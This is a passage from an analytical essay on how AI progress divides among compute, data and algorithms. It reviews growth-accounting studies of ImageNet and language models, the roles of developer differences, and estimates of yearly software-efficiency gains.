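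Nobody has trained the language models of 2012 with the compute of the 2020s, so researchers must use a formula to estimate how well those models would have scored. The shares of progress credited to each input are therefore only as accurate as these estimates.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu were the first to divide the credit among compute, data and algorithms in this way for a major AI task. They used 124 models that researchers had tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their measure of performance, $P$, is the proportion of test images for which a model's first guess is right. The formula multiplies a compute term by a data term:

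$$P = \sigma(C)\times\sigma(D), \quad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063\ln(\text{images})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $t$ is the number of years since 2012. Compute and images are multiples of the amounts used to train AlexNet, the 2012 model that made deep learning famous. AlexNet was trained on 1.28 million images. For AlexNet, $t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 percent. Its actual accuracy was about 63 percent.

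The formula uses a model's date as a proxy for its algorithms, which it doesn't measure directly. If a model from 2020 does better than one from 2014 with the same compute and the same number of images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is again the residual, here estimated as a time trend.

The formula predicts that a thousand times AlexNet's compute, used with the methods of 2012, would raise accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, though nobody has tried this or the other cases here. Ten years of better methods with no extra compute would raise it to 81 percent, and both together would raise it to only 85 percent. Compute and algorithms reinforced each other in the earlier example, but here their gains overlap because each leaves fewer errors for the other to remove.

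Erdil and Besiroglu then calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known models. Two of the pairs end with ViT-e, a very large model from 2022:

| Pair of models | Reduction in error (percentage points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Epoch AI summarises the study as attributing roughly 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. The share for algorithms ranges from 25 to 71 percent across pairs, and the share for compute is between 30 and 55 percent for most pairs. Algorithms contributed more in the early years, and compute contributed more later.

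Data's share depends heavily on the years chosen. It is zero between AlexNet and ResNet50, a model from 2015, because both learned from the same number of images. Growth accounting attributes progress only to inputs that changed, so an input that stays constant gets no share, however much the models rely on it.

The estimates are also imprecise. They imply that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, but the 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months. The sample contained so little information about the effect of extra images that Erdil and Besiroglu had to steer the fit towards plausible values in advance. The shares changed little, however, when they measured progress by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For progress from AlexNet to ViT-e, this change of measure raised data's share from 14.8 to 17.2 percent.

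### Language models, 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla law and replaced the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens with "effective" ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are yearly growth rates the team estimated. If $b$ were 0.7, a model published a year later would perform as though it had trained on twice as much text. Because training compute is roughly $6ND$, effective compute grows at the rate $a+b$ even when a developer adds no chips.

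The team collected more than 400 models and had enough information on 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured progress by how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used in language research. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing model's score. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction each year, towards the low end of the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Later estimates differ even more.

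Ho and colleagues call this saving algorithmic progress, but it includes better data, so "software progress" is the more accurate name. They then used Shapley values to divide the improvement into four parts. Three of the pairs they compared are:

| Pair of models | More parameters | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
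| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

(Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is an improved type, process text one token after another. The transformer is the design that replaced them.)

In the study's main result, scaling (more parameters and more text together) accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the gains and software for 5 to 40 percent. The range reflects differences between the pairs of models, not a margin of error. The low figure for scaling comes from the first row of the table and the high figure from the last, where the two models are only a year apart and differ mostly in size.

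The same study also gives a much more even split. At its estimated rate, software progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute, while the compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold. Together, these increased effective compute 22-billion-fold. Measured in powers of ten, physical compute supplied about 58 percent of that increase and software 42 percent. The Shapley values give software only 19 percent for the step from the recurrent network to GPT-3, which covers a slightly different period. Both approaches are reasonable, but the Shapley values divide the fall in prediction error rather than the growth in effective compute. The 22,000 figure needs some caution because no pair of models in the sample shows a saving close to that size.

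The method does poorly at measuring the effect of individual inventions. The team estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given loss about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate, but the 95 percent interval for the sevenfold figure runs from 3 to 46. Larger models and better methods also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate with any formula.

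All of these results describe pretraining up to 2023. They leave out post-training and longer computation before answering, which have since become major sources of improvement.

### Easy and hard targets

A simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a target score and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

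The trouble is that the result depends on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet:

| Target accuracy | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The estimated speed of progress changes by a factor of more than ten between the easiest target and the hardest. The paper's main formula helps explain why. The compute term can never exceed 1, so accuracy can never exceed the data term, which is 0.86 for the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's number of images. An old model with enough extra compute could eventually reach 80 percent, so much of the progress at that target could be attributed to compute. No amount of compute would get the old model to 88 percent, so almost all the progress at that target appears to come from better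 algorithms.

Language models show the same effect to a lesser degree. Ho and colleagues used the performance of three models as targets and found halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher.

Shapley values avoid the need for a single target, but they still depend on which two models a researcher compares. The same formula gives algorithms 71 percent of the credit for progress between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, another early model, but only 25 percent between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, where compute gets 50 percent. Advocates of algorithms and of compute could therefore each quote the comparison that favors their input.

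### Time saved at work

Accuracy and loss are only stand-ins for what people want from AI. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to divide the credit for gains in something closer to economic value. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing test results. Each worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. They earned $15 for an acceptable answer and $30 for a good one.

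People finished tasks sooner with newer models, taking about 8 percent less time for each additional year in the model's release date. Merali then replaced release date with training compute and found that tenfold more compute was associated with a time saving of about 6 percent. Because the training compute of such models was growing about sixfold a year, compute would account for 4.8 percentage points of an annual time saving of 8.3 percent. Merali calls the remaining 3.5 points "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". They include better algorithms, better data and users' growing experience with the tools. The paper's headline split is 56 percent for compute and 44 percent for the residual, but the rounded figures above give 58 and 42, which appear in the paper's discussion.

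This is the most recent of the estimates and the most relevant to ordinary work, but the split is very uncertain. The effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so the experiment can't rule out that compute contributed nothing, or that it contributed the whole gain. Compute's share also probably includes some of the algorithms' contribution, because the compute estimate used in the subtraction doesn't hold the release date fixed, and newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms.

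Measuring quality would also have changed the result. On writing and analysis tasks, the grades of the models' own answers rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute. But the grades of people working with the models stayed at about 4.3, whichever model they had. People's edits improved the weaker models' answers but made the best models' answers worse. Measured by the grades of people working with them, better models brought no improvement, so there is no gain to divide among the inputs.

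### Where data and talent end up

None of these formulas includes researchers or the compute used for experiments, so most of the credit for researchers' work ends up in the residual. A training method found through extremely expensive experiments therefore counts as an improvement in software. Hulten explains that in national accounts, the residual in theory captures only improvements that cost nothing, because the workers and equipment used for research are generally already among the inputs.

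The studies vary more in how they treat data. Ho and colleagues attribute the contribution of scaling to compute, while Epoch AI, summarising the same results, credits "increased compute and training data". Scaling is credited with 81 percent of the progress between the recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, but 32 of those percentage points come from more text. Merali does not measure data separately, so any gain from a larger training set counts as a gain from compute.

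Erdil and Besiroglu separate data from compute, but their data term measures only how much accuracy would rise if a developer added images and kept compute the same. The developer would then have to use a smaller model or show it each image fewer times. The 15 or 25 percent credited to data therefore covers the benefit of more varied images, and the work of processing them counts as compute.

Gains from better data, unlike gains from more data, go into the residual. A formula that counts tokens treats a trillion tokens of carefully chosen text the same as a trillion tokens of spam, just as the statistics that Abramovitz criticised counted an hour of a surgeon's work the same as an hour of a child's. If a model learns more from the good text, the formula records the gain as an improvement in efficiency. Ho and colleagues say they can't tell whether developers needed less text because the text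 was better or because their algorithms learned more from it.

Their estimates are weak evidence that almost all of the measured progress was in the part of the formula where better text would show up. Through software progress alone, the effective amount of text doubled about every nine months by their estimate, while the effective number of parameters took nearly 12 years to double. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Only the combined rate is reliable, because the formula fits almost equally well when progress is moved from one term to the other. The pattern was the reverse in image recognition, where algorithms that made better use of compute accounted for 36 percent of the gain from AlexNet to ViT-e, and algorithms that made better use of data accounted for less than 6 percent.

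Data accounts for 32 percent of the progress from the recurrent network to GPT-3 if we count only the amount of text, and 49 percent if we also count every improvement in the use of text. The higher figure overstates data's share unless algorithms had no part in that improvement. Evidence from past models can't narrow this range much further, but researchers can narrow it by training the same algorithm on older and newer data sets.

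## What separates leading developers from the rest

The estimates of past progress compare models by release date, so they treat every developer's software at a given date as equally good. A researcher at Epoch AI who had made this assumption in an earlier paper has since called it clearly false, because some companies have better algorithms and data than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers as well as dates. They wanted to know whether leading companies build better models because they use more compute or because they know something their rivals don't. (Thompson also led the study of chess, weather and oil.)

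### Comparing 809 models

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and most are from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran until 2025. The measure of performance is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, corrected for lucky guesses. The regression is:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10}C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

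Here $y$ is the score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds, which can take any value even though the score can't pass 100 percent. $C$ is training compute. Models are grouped into three release periods, and $\delta$ is the same for all models in a period. The term $\nu$ is the same for all models from one developer, and the remainder, $\varepsilon$, is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

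Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 gives its equivalent in powers of ten of compute. Between the first period and the last, $\delta$ rose by 0.69, so a developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute ($10^{0.69/0.79}$) for a given score than one in early 2023. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress, but it is again software progress, which includes better data.

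DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, while Microsoft and Nvidia get about 61 times as much. Models from the same company also differ. After allowing for date and compute, a company's model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as its model at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from specialisation, but it also suggests that companies can't reliably apply their own best methods.

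Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in performance and the developer explains 14 to 18 percent. Nearly half remains unexplained, partly because of how the team filled in missing data. It found the amount of training text for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard, and gave each modified version the same figure as its base. Compute can't explain why one version of a base model beats another when both are recorded as having the same compute.

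### The best models and the smallest

Compute looks far more important at the frontier. The team compared the best models of the first and last periods, and then the first model to score 15 percent with the smallest later model to do so:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10<sup>23.9</sup> to 10<sup>27.6</sup> | 10<sup>23.1</sup> to 10<sup>21.4</sup> |
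| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The entries don't sum exactly because of rounding.)

By these figures, the compute of the best model grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model would have with the same compute.

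The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation, which attributes 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, since a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the starting point is around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, but starting at 10<sup>22</sup> would give 52 and 81 percent. The changes in the table are sounder evidence because they don't depend on a starting point.

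The score hardly changes in the right-hand column, so a 50-fold fall in compute (nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included) must count as a gain in efficiency. Know-how therefore matters more below the frontier partly because the comparison holds the score nearly fixed. The choice of target similarly changed the speed of progress in image recognition.

Another practical reason may be that developers can experiment more often on small models, as Mertens and colleagues suggest, though their estimate of how efficiency falls with size is too imprecise to confirm this. A developer below the frontier can also learn from existing models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it through distillation. The study's compute figure for Minitron implies only about 100 billion training tokens, so it can't include the compute used to train the larger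 model.

Distillation helps much less in pushing the frontier forward. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distillation lets a developer reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't provide new ones at that scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* separates catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to match an older model, from progress at the frontier.

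### Where the data went

The regression has no term for data, so data's contribution is spread across the other terms. The amount of text counts as compute, because the team calculated compute as $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion. The formula predicts that this change alone would raise the score from 30 to about 46 percent, and it attributes the whole gain to compute.

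The developer term includes the benefit of better text, whether it comes from a good private collection or from a strong model that generates synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality data sets and teacher models among the possible ingredients of a secret sauce. Microsoft may be an example. Its small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text, which Epoch AI says probably saved a great deal of training compute. Microsoft's 61-fold advantage could therefore owe more to data than to algorithms, but the regression doesn't separate the two.

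If a developer uses special data for only one model, such as worked examples for fine-tuning or practice on exam-style questions, the gain goes into the model term instead. Such data can raise a score on MMLU-Pro without making the model much more useful. Once everyone adopts a better way of filtering web pages, the gain counts as shared progress. The study is therefore good evidence that efficiency differs between developers, but no evidence that data matters little.

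### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

The left-hand column depends on the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for 16 models, mostly large closed ones, from *Models Table*, a list on the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they warn that these are uncertain estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Combined with the list's figure of 4.5 trillion parameters, that would imply about 150 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as in the largest known training sets of 2024.

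Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights to process each token. *Models Table* counts all the weights, so using its parameter counts in $6ND$ overstates the compute of these models.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the study's figure. This is also a rough estimate, but the hardware makes the study's figure look implausible. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Each chip can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the usual number format, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

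Real training runs achieve a fraction of the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for similar chips, which would put GPT-4.5 somewhere between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Keeping the study's other numbers fixed, the results change as follows:

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's part of the 2.5-point gain |
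|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> (the study) | 5,000-fold | 2.9 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (high hardware estimate) | 600-fold | 2.2 |
| 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Epoch AI) | 80-fold | 1.5 |

Compute is still the largest contributor in every row, but in the last one it supplies about 60 percent of the gain.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about these figures and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute again makes the largest contribution, at 1.5 points. However, they enter DeepSeek V3 at 10<sup>25.8</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, at only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 16 times less. The gap probably again comes from the mixture of experts, since the model uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters at a time. With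 the lower figure, compute grew only fivefold from Llama 2 70B and contributed about 0.5 of a 1.8-point gain, which contradicts the headline result that the check was meant to support.

Measured growth in frontier compute also depends on the starting point. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the study's first period, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than 25 times that of Llama 2 70B. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, frontier compute grew only about threefold by Epoch AI's estimates.

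In the study's own data, compute appears to matter less for larger models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. For the larger models, shared software progress is therefore equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. This may partly be an artefact, because overestimating the compute of the largest models would make compute look less effective. I trust the direction of the main result, that more compute produced better models, but not the 80 to 90 percent figure.

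### Other tests and newer models

The team also used a second benchmark, the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Compute still explained 73 to 75 percent of the best models' performance. Shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times as much compute, and the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on the first benchmark. Efficiency seems to vary more when developers can target a particular skill.

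GPT-4.5 shows why the choice of test matters. It led the sample on MMLU-Pro, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Five months after the sample ended, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, very likely with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By its rough estimate, these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute used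 while answering. Adding these models lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor.

This omission is serious for anyone applying the result to the present. The study covers the last years in which pretraining alone produced most of the leading models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

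### What else a rich developer buys

A company that can afford more compute can usually afford better data and people too. If it uses these together, the regression may attribute their effects to compute. The developer term is meant to prevent this, but it relies on comparing large and small models from the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have few models in the sample, and nearly all of them are large. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but a rough 95 percent interval runs from a fifth to 550 times, so the study can't establish whether OpenAI has an efficiency advantage.

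The study could also err in the opposite direction, because some know-how comes from compute it doesn't count. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on work such as experiments and generating synthetic data. The regression counts what a developer learns from this work as that developer's own efficiency.

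Other researchers have so far cited the study more than they have tried to repeat it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that companies may keep some improvements to themselves, but argues that cheaper models would still catch up, only more slowly, as long as some progress spreads. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying them, or distilling the rivals' models. It concludes that distillation might narrow the gap several-fold, but that all three together would probably not close it. This is an informed judgement from patchy evidence, so it supports Mertens and colleagues' view of the frontier but does not confirm their numbers.

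Both the regression and the 7.5-fold figure also depend on the assumption that better software multiplies every developer's compute by the same amount, whatever the scale. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this is wrong, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of compute change over time. The gain from ten times the compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the increase is real, some of the gain they attribute to compute came from algorithms that made extra compute more useful.

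## How fast algorithms improve, and how far that depends on compute

Most published rates of software progress rest on the assumption, also made by Mertens and colleagues, that a better method multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor. The rates range from about threefold to sixteenfold a year. At the lower rate, a developer needs a third as much training compute after one year to build an equally good model, and about 1/240 as much after five. At the higher rate, the developer would need less than a millionth as much after five years.

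### Following the cheapest model

One way to measure the rate of improvement is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, in MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress. For each level of a combined benchmark score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly rate for that level. Epoch AI gives the median across levels as 16-fold a year.

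The compute used to reach a given level of performance fell about twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold a year at another. Each trend line is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies a 244 million-fold gain a year (5<sup>12</sup>). More plausibly, xAI had used far more compute than that level of performance required.

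Scher checked whether such models were driving the result by leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The median stayed at 16, while a weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The median is therefore fairly robust, but it describes how quickly followers catch up, and followers can distil the leader's model without the compute that went into it being counted as theirs. Newer models also tend to compute for longer before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

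### Fitting a formula to every model

The alternative is to assume a formula that relates capability to compute and software, then fit it to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a measure that could cover both weak and strong models, since most benchmarks are too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then assumed that

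$$S = m\ln C + q$$

where $S$ is capability, $C$ is training compute, $m$ is the return to compute and $q$ is the quality of the software. To estimate $m$, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the members of each family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to do as much, $\ln C$ would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means about six times as much compute. Software progress was therefore worth about sixfold a year.

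Much of the uncertainty comes from $m$. A lower $m$ means that compute does less for capability, so software must have done more. The Llama 2 family gives an $m$ of 0.20 and a fourfold rate of software progress, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold rate. The team could not explain the difference.

Other reasonable choices changed the result about as much. Estimating $m$ from all the models together gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on how the team defined the frontier. This method probably attributes some software gains to compute, because models with more compute also tend to have better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. Tracking the least compute needed to reach each of ten capability ranges over time gave a median of 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

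*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to real work, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1 percent more compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45 percent longer. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year for compute alone to explain the doubling. It grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better software to explain.

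The 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 37. Unlike loss, the time horizon includes some of the benefit of post-training, but the estimate of the return to compute uses only two families of models.

Formulas that treat software as depending only on the date also ignore differences between developers, which Parker Whitfill has argued could bias the results in either direction. He estimates that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the rate in the 2024 study of language models that growth accounting relied on.

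### The price of running a model

Prices offer a separate check on how fast algorithms improve. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used what companies charged for 2024 and 2025 models to calculate the cost of running each one through a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because anyone can run them. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining price decline was about threefold a year.

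This is a rate for inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A small model trained on a great deal of text may be cheap to run but expensive to train, so the rate's agreement with the training estimates confirms them less strongly than it appears to. The rate also depends on the target, as in image recognition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. But the cost of running the newest frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and worked through problems at greater length.

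| Evidence | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| METR time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Cheapest model at a fixed score | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Price of running open-weight models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 7 |

(The ranges are not comparable. The third covers the different Llama families and the fourth covers score levels, while the others are statistical intervals.)

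Regarding the first row, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its two- to sixfold range from a 2024 study. That range matches the error margin that the study of 231 models originally published. Epoch AI's later calculation with updated data gives the much wider margin in the table.

Anson Ho, who worked on the studies behind the first and third rows, gave a personal estimate of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho meant this to include post-training, which none of the estimates fully captures because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it. The only direct figure Ho found was an informal one from Anthropic, threefold a year, given without explanation. There is good evidence that algorithms improve several times a year, but not enough to settle on a particular number.

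*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of that rate, three of which were between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, from researchers who had retrained old designs to measure how much each improvement contributed, was only 9 percent a year.

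### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold software gain found through growth accounting for roughly the decade to 2023. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they removed or replaced one part of the system, trained it again, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

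| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer optimiser, instead of a simpler one | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Better schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the measured effects of individual changes overstates their joint effect. When the team reversed four changes at once to recreate an early transformer, multiplying their separate effects gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

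They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced. The total gain at this small scale was 7.9-fold. For changes they couldn't easily test, they used published estimates, which added a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to 76-fold, and the supposed gain was still about 290 times larger than that.

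### Why a gain can grow with compute

The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. To describe this, they replaced the usual single multiplier with a function, the compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$. The new method using $C/f(C)$ of compute matches the old method using $C$. If $f(C)$ is 3 at every budget, switching to the new method always has the same effect as tripling compute.

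Suppose that both methods follow power laws once the loss that no model can remove, $E$, has gone:

$$L_{\text{old}} - E = kC^{-a}, \quad L_{\text{new}} - E = k'C^{-b}$$

Let $C'$ be the compute that the new method needs to match the old one. Setting the two losses equal gives $k'(C')^{-b} = kC^{-a}$, and therefore $C' = (k'/k)^{1/b}\,C^{a/b}$. The gain is the old budget divided by the new one:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{k}{k'}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

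If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If $b$ is larger, the new method's loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gain rises with $C$ and has no upper limit within the formula.

For the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues found $k = 39.7$ and $a = 0.067$. For the early transformer, $k' = 74.9$ and $b = 0.089$. The exponent on $C$ is then about 0.25, so ten times the compute makes the gain about 1.8 times larger. The same constants also answer the reverse question of how much compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer:

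| Budget (FLOP) | Saving from replacing an LSTM with this budget | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer with this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 7-fold | 14-fold |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 22-fold | 62-fold |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 70-fold | 280-fold |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 220-fold | 1,300-fold |

The last column is larger because the LSTM needs a bigger budget, and the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues use this second way of counting. Their main results are for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

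At that budget, they credit a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers with the model sizes that Kaplan's team had recommended, and a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction. The other changes they include, later refinements and mixtures of experts, contribute a further factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the gains add instead of multiplying, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

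The Chinchilla correction depends on scale for a different reason. Kaplan's proportions were nearly right for small models and became worse as budgets grew. The team's formula gives almost no gain from correcting them at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and about 18-fold at 10<sup>24</sup>. (The formula uses the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate, and it assumes that developers really followed Kaplan's advice.)

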